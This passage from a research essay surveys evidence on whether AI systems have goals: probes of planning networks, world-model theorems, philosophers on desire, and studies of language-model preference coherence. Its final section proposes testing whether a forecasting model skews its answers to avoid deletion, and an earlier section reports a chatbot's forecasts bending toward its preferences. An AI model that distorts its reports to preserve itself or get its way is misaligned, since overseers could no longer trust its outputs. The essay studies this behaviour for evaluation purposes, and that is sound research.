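Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that had learned the game from reward, with no separate world model. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict from the network's activations which way the agent would next push a box off each square. Together these predictions traced routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and changed when the agent appeared to find a problem. They became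 more accurate when the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving.

To test whether these plans affected behaviour, they built levels with a short route and a long one, and altered the network's activations to represent the long route. Depending on the layer altered, the agent walked the long way in 90 to 99 per cent of cases and pushed a box the long way in 56 to 81 per cent. Random changes of a similar size succeeded at most about a third of the time.

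*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker et al., 2025) explains much of how another network of this type plans. The network has separate sets of activations for moves up, down, left and right. Its weights extend a route by one square in the relevant direction, so they encode part of how the game works. Walls produce negative activations, which can spread back along a route and cancel it. If two routes compete, the one with the stronger activations suppresses the other.

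An activation for pushing a box right therefore predicts the push, helps cause it, and affects whether the policy selects that route over others. Taufeeque and colleagues compare these activations to both value estimates and plans. The activations resemble Millikan's representations that both describe and direct, and calling them either beliefs or desires would leave out part of what they do.

The network's preference for short routes is even harder to find in any one state. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1, and the agent usually takes the shorter route, but the activations don't represent route length. Routes grow a few squares at a time, so the shorter one usually connects box and target first and then suppresses the other. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make the agent take the longer of two routes. "It prefers short routes and believes this one is shorter" describes the agent's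 usual behaviour well, but neither half corresponds to a separate state in the network.

They present their network as a real example of what Hubinger and colleagues had only imagined, a trained network that itself searches for ways to reach a goal. Their network is small and learned from reward, so it doesn't show that training a predictor on fixed data would produce such a network.

### Recovering a world model from a policy

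The Sokoban network had learned part of a world model because it needed one to plan. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a more general result. They consider policies that take a goal as an input, in environments that have finitely many states, all of which the agent can observe and can reach from any other. A goal may consist of up to n steps to complete in order. If an agent succeeds at all such goals at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent, its policy determines the probability P of every transition, with an error of at most

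√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The method is to give the agent choices between two goals and observe which it pursues. Suppose the corridor robot will make 100 trips to the left and is told to commit in advance to finding food either at most k times or more than k times. A good robot will choose "more than k" when k is 89 or less and "at most k" when k is 90 or more. An observer can infer from these choices that the chance of food on the left is about 0.9, without looking inside the robot. For P = 0.9 and an optimal agent, the formula limits the error to about 0.04 when n is 101 and 0.004 when n is 10,001.

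The result doesn't apply to agents that only have to get the next step right. To find food on a single trip, the robot needs to know that left is better, but not that the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.2. Richens and colleagues proved that you can't work out any useful limits on the transition probabilities from even a perfect policy for such goals.

They also tested a version of the method on agents in an artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the recovered probabilities were still accurate on average. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that can't observe everything or that choose partly at random, and shows that it also holds for agents with a narrower range of goals.

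The theorem strongly supports the belief half of the Humean picture, since an agent that can meet many long-term goals must contain information about how its actions change the world. However, Richens and colleagues point out that it doesn't show that the agent uses this information to plan. The theorem also doesn't explain where a ranking of outcomes comes from or show that the agent has goals of its own, because the proof takes a policy and its goals as inputs and derives the world model from them.

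The theorem suggests when a trained policy is likely to represent facts separately from preferences. A robot that has to find food on some days and avoid it on others needs information about the corridor that it can use for either goal. The CoinRun agent always had the same goal in training, so it could learn what to do without separating what would happen from what it was trying to achieve.

### Philosophers on whether such systems have desires

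In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) argues that systems trained by reinforcement learning are agents and that those trained by supervised learning, which copies correct examples, are not. Both kinds of system learn to give suitable outputs for their inputs, but only reinforcement learning responds to how useful an output is. It therefore produces systems that use the effects of their outputs on later inputs to do well over a series of steps.

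This distinction captures an important difference, because the corridor robot that copies a log would learn the same policy whether or not going left led to food. But the boundary is less clear than it looks. Suppose developers train one robot with rewards and a second to copy it exactly. If the difference depends only on how each robot learned, the first is an agent and the second isn't, even though they behave identically. The distinction is also hard to apply in practice because, by Russo's result, repeatedly copying only one's own successful attempts amounts to REINFORCE.

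Timothy Schroeder's *Three Faces of Desire* (2004) argues that to desire something is to treat it as a reward that drives learning. On this theory, a network would have no desires once its training ended, however reliably it fetched food. During training, the CoinRun system would have come closer to desiring the coin than the right-hand end, if we count the program that issued the rewards as part of the system. Theories that define desire by what a system is disposed to do imply that it came closer to desiring the right-hand end.

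Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argue in *AI Wellbeing* (2025) that language agents have beliefs and desires according to several leading theories. These agents are programs that combine a language model with a written memory of observations, goals and plans. They fit the Humean picture unusually well, because someone could change the goal "open a café" to "open a bookshop" and leave the rest of the memory as it was. But the language model still has to interpret both the goal and the rest of the memory, so their separation in the text doesn't mean that the network has separate states for them. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein are more cautious about language models themselves. They think the models meet the main conditions for representing the world, but find the evidence that they have stable dispositions to act inconclusive.

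The talk *Desire homuncularism* sets a higher standard, requiring complex desires about the world to be built from simpler ones. A person's wish to open a café might rest on simpler desires for food, company and security. The Go-playing program AlphaGo seems to have no simpler desires beneath its pursuit of winning, and the talk suggests that language models may lack them too. This might explain why it seems odd to say that AlphaGo really cares about winning. But the CoinRun agent shows that a system can skilfully pursue the wrong thing without caring in this deeper sense.

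### What post-training adds to a base model

If a base model mostly supplies forecasts, one might expect post-training to supply the preferences. There is a mathematical version of this idea. When reinforcement learning rewards a model for its responses but penalises it for moving away from the base model, the best possible policy is

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) × exp(R(x, y) / β),

where π₀ is the base model and β is the strength of the penalty. Rafael Rafailov and colleagues pointed out in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) that one can therefore recover the ranking of responses by comparing the two models. Suppose a base model gives a polite and a rude reply a probability of 0.5 each, and training changes these to 0.9 and 0.1. If training has reached the best policy, the polite reply's reward must be higher by β × ln 9, or about 2.2β.

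If the base model had already given the polite reply a probability of 0.9, the same final model would imply that the two replies earned equal reward. From the final probabilities alone, we can't tell how much of the tendency came from predicting what people write and how much from reward. On this account, the ranking is in the difference between the base and final models, and neither model has to store it separately.

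Post-training may also add new abilities. Yang Yue and colleagues (2025) tested whether reinforcement learning does so in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* Models did better after reinforcement learning when they had one attempt at each problem, but the base models solved as many problems or more when they had a large number of attempts. For example, suppose a base model solves each of two problems 2 per cent of the time, while the trained model solves one 80 per cent of the time and never solves the other. The trained model succeeds 20 times as often on average, but the base model will almost certainly solve both problems if it has 256 attempts at each.

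This suggests that the training mostly made the model use its existing methods more often. The REINFORCE rule can likewise strengthen only actions the policy has tried. But small changes can add up to something new, because each update also changes what the model tries next. In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues trained for longer and on more varied tasks, and reported that their model solved some problems its base model never solved, however many attempts it made. Greater skill, greater persistence or both could explain why the post-trained models Qin and colleagues studied gave up less often after a failed test.

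Preferences from post-training can also change a model's forecasts, as in the coin-flip test by Marks and colleagues. A coin is no more likely to land heads because a chatbot prefers the task that follows. The post-trained model would therefore have stayed near 50 per cent if its forecasts and preferences had been fully separate. Its answers were worse forecasts of fair coin flips than the base model's, although it was predicting text about a coin and might have learned that conversations involving Claude tend to go the way Claude prefers.

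## How to test whether a system ranks outcomes

The coin-flip test by Marks and colleagues detected a preference in a forecast. Most tests instead start from a system's behaviour and look for a utility function that the behaviour maximises. Such a function always exists, because for any policy we can assign a utility of 1 to every history (a complete sequence of observations and actions) that the policy could produce, and 0 to every other history. The policy then always gets 1, the highest possible score. The robot that turns left whenever its table contains a 9 maximises a function that assigns 1 to doing exactly that, and a stone maximises a function that assigns 1 to lying still. Finding a utility function that fits a system's behaviour therefore doesn't by itself show that the system ranks outcomes.

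The trick achieves even less for the imitator in the corridor, which goes left 60 per cent of the time. This robot could produce any sequence of lefts and rights, so every history gets a 1 and all outcomes tie, which isn't a ranking in the sense used here.

### Ruling out goals made to measure

A utility function built this way only restates the behaviour in numbers. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, point out that any measure of goal-directedness has to exclude such functions. They do this by limiting what utility can depend on. Suppose it may depend on whether the robot gets food but not on how the robot moves. That leaves only three kinds of utility function: food is better, no food is better, or the two are equally good. None of them explains a robot that always goes left, wherever the food is.

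Another way is to prefer simple goals. A function that specifies the correct turn on each of 100 trips needs 100 entries, whereas "food is better than no food" covers any number of trips. But this helps only when there is plenty of behaviour to explain. If a robot chooses once between left and right, no description of a goal is shorter than "it went left". Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) make this objection in *Discovering Agents* to a measure that counts a system as an agent if a goal gives a shorter description of its behaviour.

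Another reason to attribute a goal to a system is that the goal can predict its behaviour in new situations. The preference for food predicts the turn on trip 101, or in a corridor with the food on the other side, which can't be worked out from the list of 100 turns alone.

Each of these restrictions could exclude the real goal. Someone who records only whether a robot finds food will miss the goal of a robot that is looking for loose screws. MacDermott and colleagues accept this and say that a low score means a lack of evidence for a goal, not evidence that there is none.

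### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued in *The Intentional Stance* (1987) that we are justified in ascribing beliefs and desires to a system when this helps us to predict it. We can sometimes predict a system from the laws of physics, or from what its designers built it to do. When it is too complicated for either, we can assume that it has certain beliefs and desires and work out what it would rationally do. Someone playing chess against a computer, for example, can expect it to protect its queen without tracing the electricity through its circuits.

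This excludes goals that only redescribe what a system has already done. However, it seems to make having a goal depend on the observer. An engineer who has read the corridor robot's few lines of code can predict its behaviour perfectly without mentioning goals. A defender could reply that the preference for food still exists, since even people who have never seen the code can use it to predict what the robot will do in any corridor.

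A second difficulty is that behaviour can fit a goal by accident. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. The rock blocks the pipe as well as anything could, but it would still be the same size if the pipe were wider.

### Changing what the actions lead to

Kenton and colleagues turn this into a test. They define an agent as a system that would change its behaviour if its actions had different effects. In their example, a mouse stands on the middle of three squares and can go left or right. There is ice, so it ends up where it meant to go only 75 per cent of the time and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Choosing right gets the cheese with probability

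0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7,

and choosing left gets it with probability 0.3. If someone moves the cheese, so that it is on the right with probability only 0.1, these figures change places. They also change places if the cheese stays where it is but the mouse slips 75 per cent of the time. A mouse that wants cheese, and knows about the change, should switch to left in both cases.

The same test works in the corridor. Suppose the chance of food was 0.9 on the left and 0.2 on the right, and someone swaps the two. The planner, which picks the side with the higher predicted chance of food, receives the new chances. One imitator copies robots that went left 60 per cent of the time. The other copies robots that followed the light, which stays on the left in this test when the chances are swapped.

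| Robot | Goes left before | Finds food before | Goes left after | Finds food after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 100% | 90% | 0% | 90% |
| Imitator | 60% | 62% | 60% | 48% |
| Imitator that follows the light | 95% | 87% | 95% | 24% |

Only the planner changes sides after the swap. Before it, the light-follower is nearly as successful as the planner, so someone who watched only those trips might think both were seeking food.

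The result depends on what information each robot can get. If nobody had updated the planner's table, the planner would have kept going left, because its information about the food would have been wrong. The light-follower has no input for the new table. An imitator trained on logs of robots that consulted such tables might well have changed sides. So a robot that fails may lack the information, the ability to use it, or the preference, and an experimenter has to rule out the first two explanations before concluding that it lacks the preference.

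Changing sides isn't enough to pass, either. Suppose the robot that looks for a 9 turns right when it finds none. If the chance of food falls from 0.9 to 0.8 on the left and stays at 0.2 on the right, no 9s are left in the table and the robot turns right, where food is less likely. It has responded to a change in what its actions lead to, but not because it prefers any outcome. Kenton and colleagues therefore add a check that the response disappears when the action has no effect. If food is equally likely on both sides, a robot that wants food has no reason to choose differently when the chance is 0.8 instead of 0.9. The robot that looks for a 9 would still turn left at 0.9 and right at 0.8, so it fails.

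A similar check separates what an agent wants from the means to it. Suppose the mouse is equally likely to get the cheese wherever it ends up. If it then stops adjusting to how slippery the ice is, that would show that it cared about its position only because of the cheese. Outcome devaluation, the method used with rats and levers, instead changes how much the animal likes the result and leaves the effect of the action the same.

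Whether a trained network passes depends on whether its training counts as part of the system. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat carries on as before, although its designers would have built it differently had they known. Kenton and colleagues think that, similarly, a policy learned by reinforcement generally fails once its parameters are fixed, while the policy and its training process together pass. They conclude that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them. This fits Millikan's example of chicks, whose response to the hen's call is useful because of natural selection. However, a network with fixed parameters can still pass if its input describes the change. For example, a language model may pass when a command fails and the error message appears in its prompt.

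Kenton and colleagues prove that their full procedure correctly identifies agents and their goals, but under demanding assumptions. The experimenter must be able to change every relevant relationship in the environment, and any agent must respond in the best possible way to every change. Real systems make mistakes, so a graded measure is useful.

### Scoring how well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott and colleagues developed such a measure from Dennett's idea. They take a utility function and work out how a system would behave if it pursued that function with a given level of competence, β. The predicted probability of action a is proportional to

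exp(β × EU(a)),

where EU(a) is the action's expected utility. When β is zero, the prediction is that the system acts at random, and as β grows, the prediction is that it almost always takes the best action. They choose the β that fits best, and the score is

average of ln(predicted probability of the action taken) − ln(1 / number of actions).

The score measures how much better the goal predicts the behaviour than random guessing does. In the paper's example, a mouse can see which side the cheese is on and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best prediction based on that goal gives the move a probability of 0.8, so the average natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the mouse's actual move is −0.50. Random guessing gives −0.69, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions.

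In the corridor, the score shows why a single situation can mislead. Suppose each robot knows which version of the corridor it is in, and utility depends only on food:

| Robot | Original corridor | Swapped corridor | Both, equally often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Always goes left | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Imitator | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 |

In the original corridor, the robot that always goes left gets the same score as the planner. It also gets the maximum score in the swapped corridor, because β can be negative, so consistently avoiding food scores as high as consistently seeking it. Scoring the two versions together makes it clear that neither a preference for food nor an aversion to it predicts what this robot does. The imitator goes towards the side more likely to have food 60 per cent of the time in one version and 40 per cent in the other, which averages to chance.

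If utility could also depend on the robot's movements, "left is better than right" would predict the second robot perfectly, and the triviality would return. MacDermott and colleagues note that scoring a language model against the text it outputs would therefore not be very informative. A researcher would have to score the model against something the text affects, such as whether a program passes its tests.

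They tried the measure on a small grid where an agent has to reach a corner without being blown off a cliff. As they made the agent act at random more often, its score fell towards zero. They then enlarged the target area, and the score of the best policy for reaching it fell too, because success at an easy task is weaker evidence that the agent was trying. But the score stayed high when a program searched for the utility function that best fitted the agent's behaviour. The agent always went to the nearest part of the target, so a narrower goal than the real one explained its behaviour better.

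Calculating the measure requires running different policies in the environment, which may take too much computing power for large systems. The measure also covers only the situations that come up in the test. Two nearly identical policies, like the two models that behaved alike until they reached a gate, can get very different scores if one early difference takes them to different places.

### Are language models' preferences coherent?

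Researchers can ask a language model what it prefers instead of watching what it does. For *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, including "You receive a pet parrot" and one in which AIs gain the right to own property. They showed pairs of these to 23 language models and asked which outcome each model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked repeatedly, and in both orders because models may favour whichever option comes first.

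They then fitted a utility function that allows for inconsistent answers. Each outcome has an average utility μ and a variance σ², and the probability of choosing x over y is

Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1. If the averages are 1 and 0 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time.

Unlike the trivial function over histories, this fit could have failed. It had only two numbers per outcome to explain preferences across 124,750 possible pairs of 500 outcomes, and the researchers tested it on answers they had left out. They also looked for cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. If a model decided every pair by tossing a coin, a quarter of triples would be cycles, but for the largest models the figure was below 1 per cent. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at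 its expected utility, and simple classifiers could predict the fitted utilities from these models' activations.

Some of the preferences were ones no developer would have chosen. The fitted utilities implied that OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, though it may deny such preferences if someone asks directly.

### One ranking or several?

Researchers disagree about how stable these preferences are. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports that the coherence Mazeika and colleagues found persisted across seven languages, changes in phrasing and capitalisation, different option labels, and unrelated text before the question. But its subtitle states that deployment context, a bigger change than rewording, "reshapes" a model's preferences. It also reports that when researchers gave models questionnaires designed for people, the results shifted with the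 language, question order and answer format.

*From Stability to Inconsistency* (2025) reports that most evaluations of moral preferences use only one phrasing, so they miss important inconsistencies that several phrasings reveal. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites earlier work in which models' apparent consistency depended strongly on how researchers asked the questions, and their stated preferences differed substantially from their choices.

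*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tests whether such inconsistencies are only noise around a single ranking. Suppose a model always chooses a library over a car park, and chooses a park over the library 60 per cent of the time. If each option has one score, and the same kind of random noise affects all of them, the model should choose the park over the car park at least as often as it chooses the library over the car park. In this example, it should always choose the park. The study found significant violations of this rule in every model and dataset it tested, which no single ranking with that kind of noise could explain.

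A mixture of rankings could produce these violations. Suppose that 60 per cent of the time the model answers like someone who ranks park, library, car park, in that order, and otherwise like someone who ranks library, car park, park. It chooses the park over the car park only 60 per cent of the time. There are still no cycles, because it usually chooses the park over either alternative. So the low rate of cycles that Mazeika and colleagues found is compatible with these violations. Their fitted function might also still fit the choices, because it allows more noise for some outcomes than others, and a single ranking with a very noisy score for the park would produce much the same figures.

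We would expect a mixture if a language model imitates different characters. But even a single coherent ranking wouldn't show that the model has its own preferences, since a model that predicts one consistent person's answers will also give consistent answers. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that large models end up with similar utilities because they learned from overlapping text, which could be true whether the models have preferences or only predict answers.

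Comparing base models with their post-trained versions would help. A base model has no default character, so researchers would have to put the same questions into several texts with different speakers and have the model continue each one. A ranking that changed completely with the speaker would belong to the characters, but any part that stayed the same would be a better candidate for the model's own preference. Researchers could also make the coin-flip test fairer by using the base model's own answers to choose the tasks, then checking whether its forecasts of the coin leaned towards the tasks it had chosen.

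### Preferences that don't motivate

A preference should affect what a system does. Mazeika and colleagues asked models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, and the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. However, these are still questions about preferences, just without a list of options.

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether models would work harder for outcomes they prefer. They fitted utilities for seven post-trained models in the same way, and the utilities correctly predicted 94 per cent of the choices left out of the fitting. They then asked each model to write essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. The prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would pay for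 a particular outcome if the model's entry won. There were two versions of the prompt, one offering an outcome the model ranked near the top and the other an outcome it ranked near the bottom. Three other language models, which did not know about the promise, judged which of the two resulting pieces was better.

| Comparison | How often the first piece won |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against dispreferred outcome | 51% |
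| Told to make a special effort against not told | 77% |
| Told it is "world-class" against told it is "skilled" | 61% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 41% |

In 8,400 comparisons, promising the models an outcome they preferred made no reliable difference to the quality of their work. Larger differences in utility didn't change this, nor did letting the models reason before writing an essay. A direct instruction to try harder did improve their work, so they weren't already doing their best. They also wrote worse when the promised outcome was harmful, so they weren't ignoring it.

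This resembles the patients with auto-activation deficit, who squeezed a handgrip harder when told to but not when they could win more money. On Smith's account, a desire disposes whoever has it to do what they believe will satisfy it. If the models believed that better work would save more lives, their stated preference for saving lives was not a desire in this sense. But they may not have believed it, since the sponsor was obviously fictional. Their weaker work for harmful causes could also be a habit from safety training, triggered by harmful wording. Zhou and Ackerman didn't test the most advanced models, and they cite a study by Katarina Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences did predict their advice about donations and which requests they refused. The result is still good evidence against treating a coherent set of answers as a set of goals.

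### Can any measurement settle the matter?

Rajcic and Søgaard think that neither watching a system's behaviour nor looking inside it will measure its goals objectively. They argue that it is hard to say exactly what a mouse wants when it runs to some cheese, and that the best behaviour is sometimes indistinguishable from random behaviour. If there is no cheese in the maze, wandering about is as good a way to get it as any. A mouse that will fall into a black hole whichever way it turns may look as if it is trying to reach the black hole. They add that when two mice compete for the same cheese, each has to guess what the other will do, including whether it is bluffing, and the calculations soon become impractical.

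The first two cases are not serious problems for MacDermott and colleagues. Their measure gives a score of zero when actions can't affect the outcome, which is correct if the score measures evidence, because nobody could learn what the mouse wants from such a maze. The remedy is to test the mouse in a different maze. The case of the competing mice is harder, since most real systems deal with people or other systems that respond to them.

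Rajcic and Søgaard also argue that different networks can implement the same goal in entirely different ways, so no particular internal state has to correspond to it. To show this, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks. Classifiers trained to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned did no better than guessing.

This shows that a network's task can be hard to read directly from its weights, but one could probably tell the two groups apart by giving each network some examples to sort. Researchers who look for goals also usually study the activations of a single network rather than the weights of many. Bush and colleagues, for example, used activations to find the Sokoban network's plans and change them. A stronger point is that part of a goal may lie outside the system. A mouse that has learned to look for something yellow may be pursuing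 cheese without representing it as cheese, so even a complete description of its brain might not be enough to determine whether it is after cheese or yellow things.

The best reply is to combine both kinds of evidence. Independent evidence of what a robot believes could show whether it went the wrong way by mistake or because it didn't want the food.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, looked for such evidence by having the language model GPT-OSS-20B navigate mazes drawn in text. The model chose the best move less often as the mazes got larger and had more walls, but rotating or reflecting a maze made no significant difference. It could also fetch a key to open a door that blocked its way. When there was a key but no door, it still picked up the key in 17 per cent of attempts, perhaps because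 keys are usually useful in games.

The researchers then trained classifiers to reconstruct the maze from the model's activations. The classifiers labelled about 70 per cent of squares correctly and, on average, placed the goal within two squares of its true position. An average of 58 per cent of the moves that were mistakes in the real maze would have been among the best moves if the reconstructed map had been right. Many of the model's mistakes may therefore have come from a poor map rather than from a failure to pursue the goal.

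This answers part of the objection, because it shows how to judge a system's actions against its own beliefs. But the 58 per cent figure is less impressive than it looks. There were only four possible moves, and often two of them led towards a goal, so even an unrelated map would make some mistakes look sensible. When the researchers altered activations to move the goal or the model's position, the model's choices changed only if they altered every layer at once. They say that establishing a causal link remains an open problem. Because the prompt told the model where to go, the experiment can show how well the model pursued a goal but not whether it had one of its own.

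Rajcic and Søgaard concede that measures of goal-directedness can be useful if researchers make their assumptions clear. Such measures may be enough to test whether a predictor ranks outcomes. We can find out whether a robot ranks food above no food without knowing exactly what it wants, and we can use the swapped corridor to test this in the planner.

### Testing a system that only makes forecasts

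A predictor such as the one LawZero plans only answers questions, so a test has to use the effects of its answers. One could ask it for the chance of rain tomorrow, telling it in some trials that its operators will delete it if its forecast is above one half, and in others that they will delete it if its forecast is below one half. Neither rule affects whether it rains, so a predictor that ranks no outcomes should give the same forecast in every trial. A predictor that prefers not to be deleted might lower its forecast under the first rule and raise it under the second. One could also replace deletion with any other outcome the predictor might have a preference about, such as a donation or the release of a rival model.

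A shift would not prove that the predictor had preferences of its own. People skew their forecasts when their jobs depend on them, and a model that imitates people might do the same. To check, one could ask it to continue the forecasts of someone who would be glad to see the model deleted. If the shift reversed, it probably came from the character being imitated. If it stayed the same, a preference in the model would be the better explanation.

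Giving the same forecast every time would be weaker evidence that a predictor doesn't rank outcomes than it seems, because a predictor that cared about being deleted might recognise an invented threat and ignore it. The test would be more convincing if the forecasts had real effects and the predictor had good reason to believe in them, but then a predictor that ranked outcomes would have a chance to bring about the ones it preferred.
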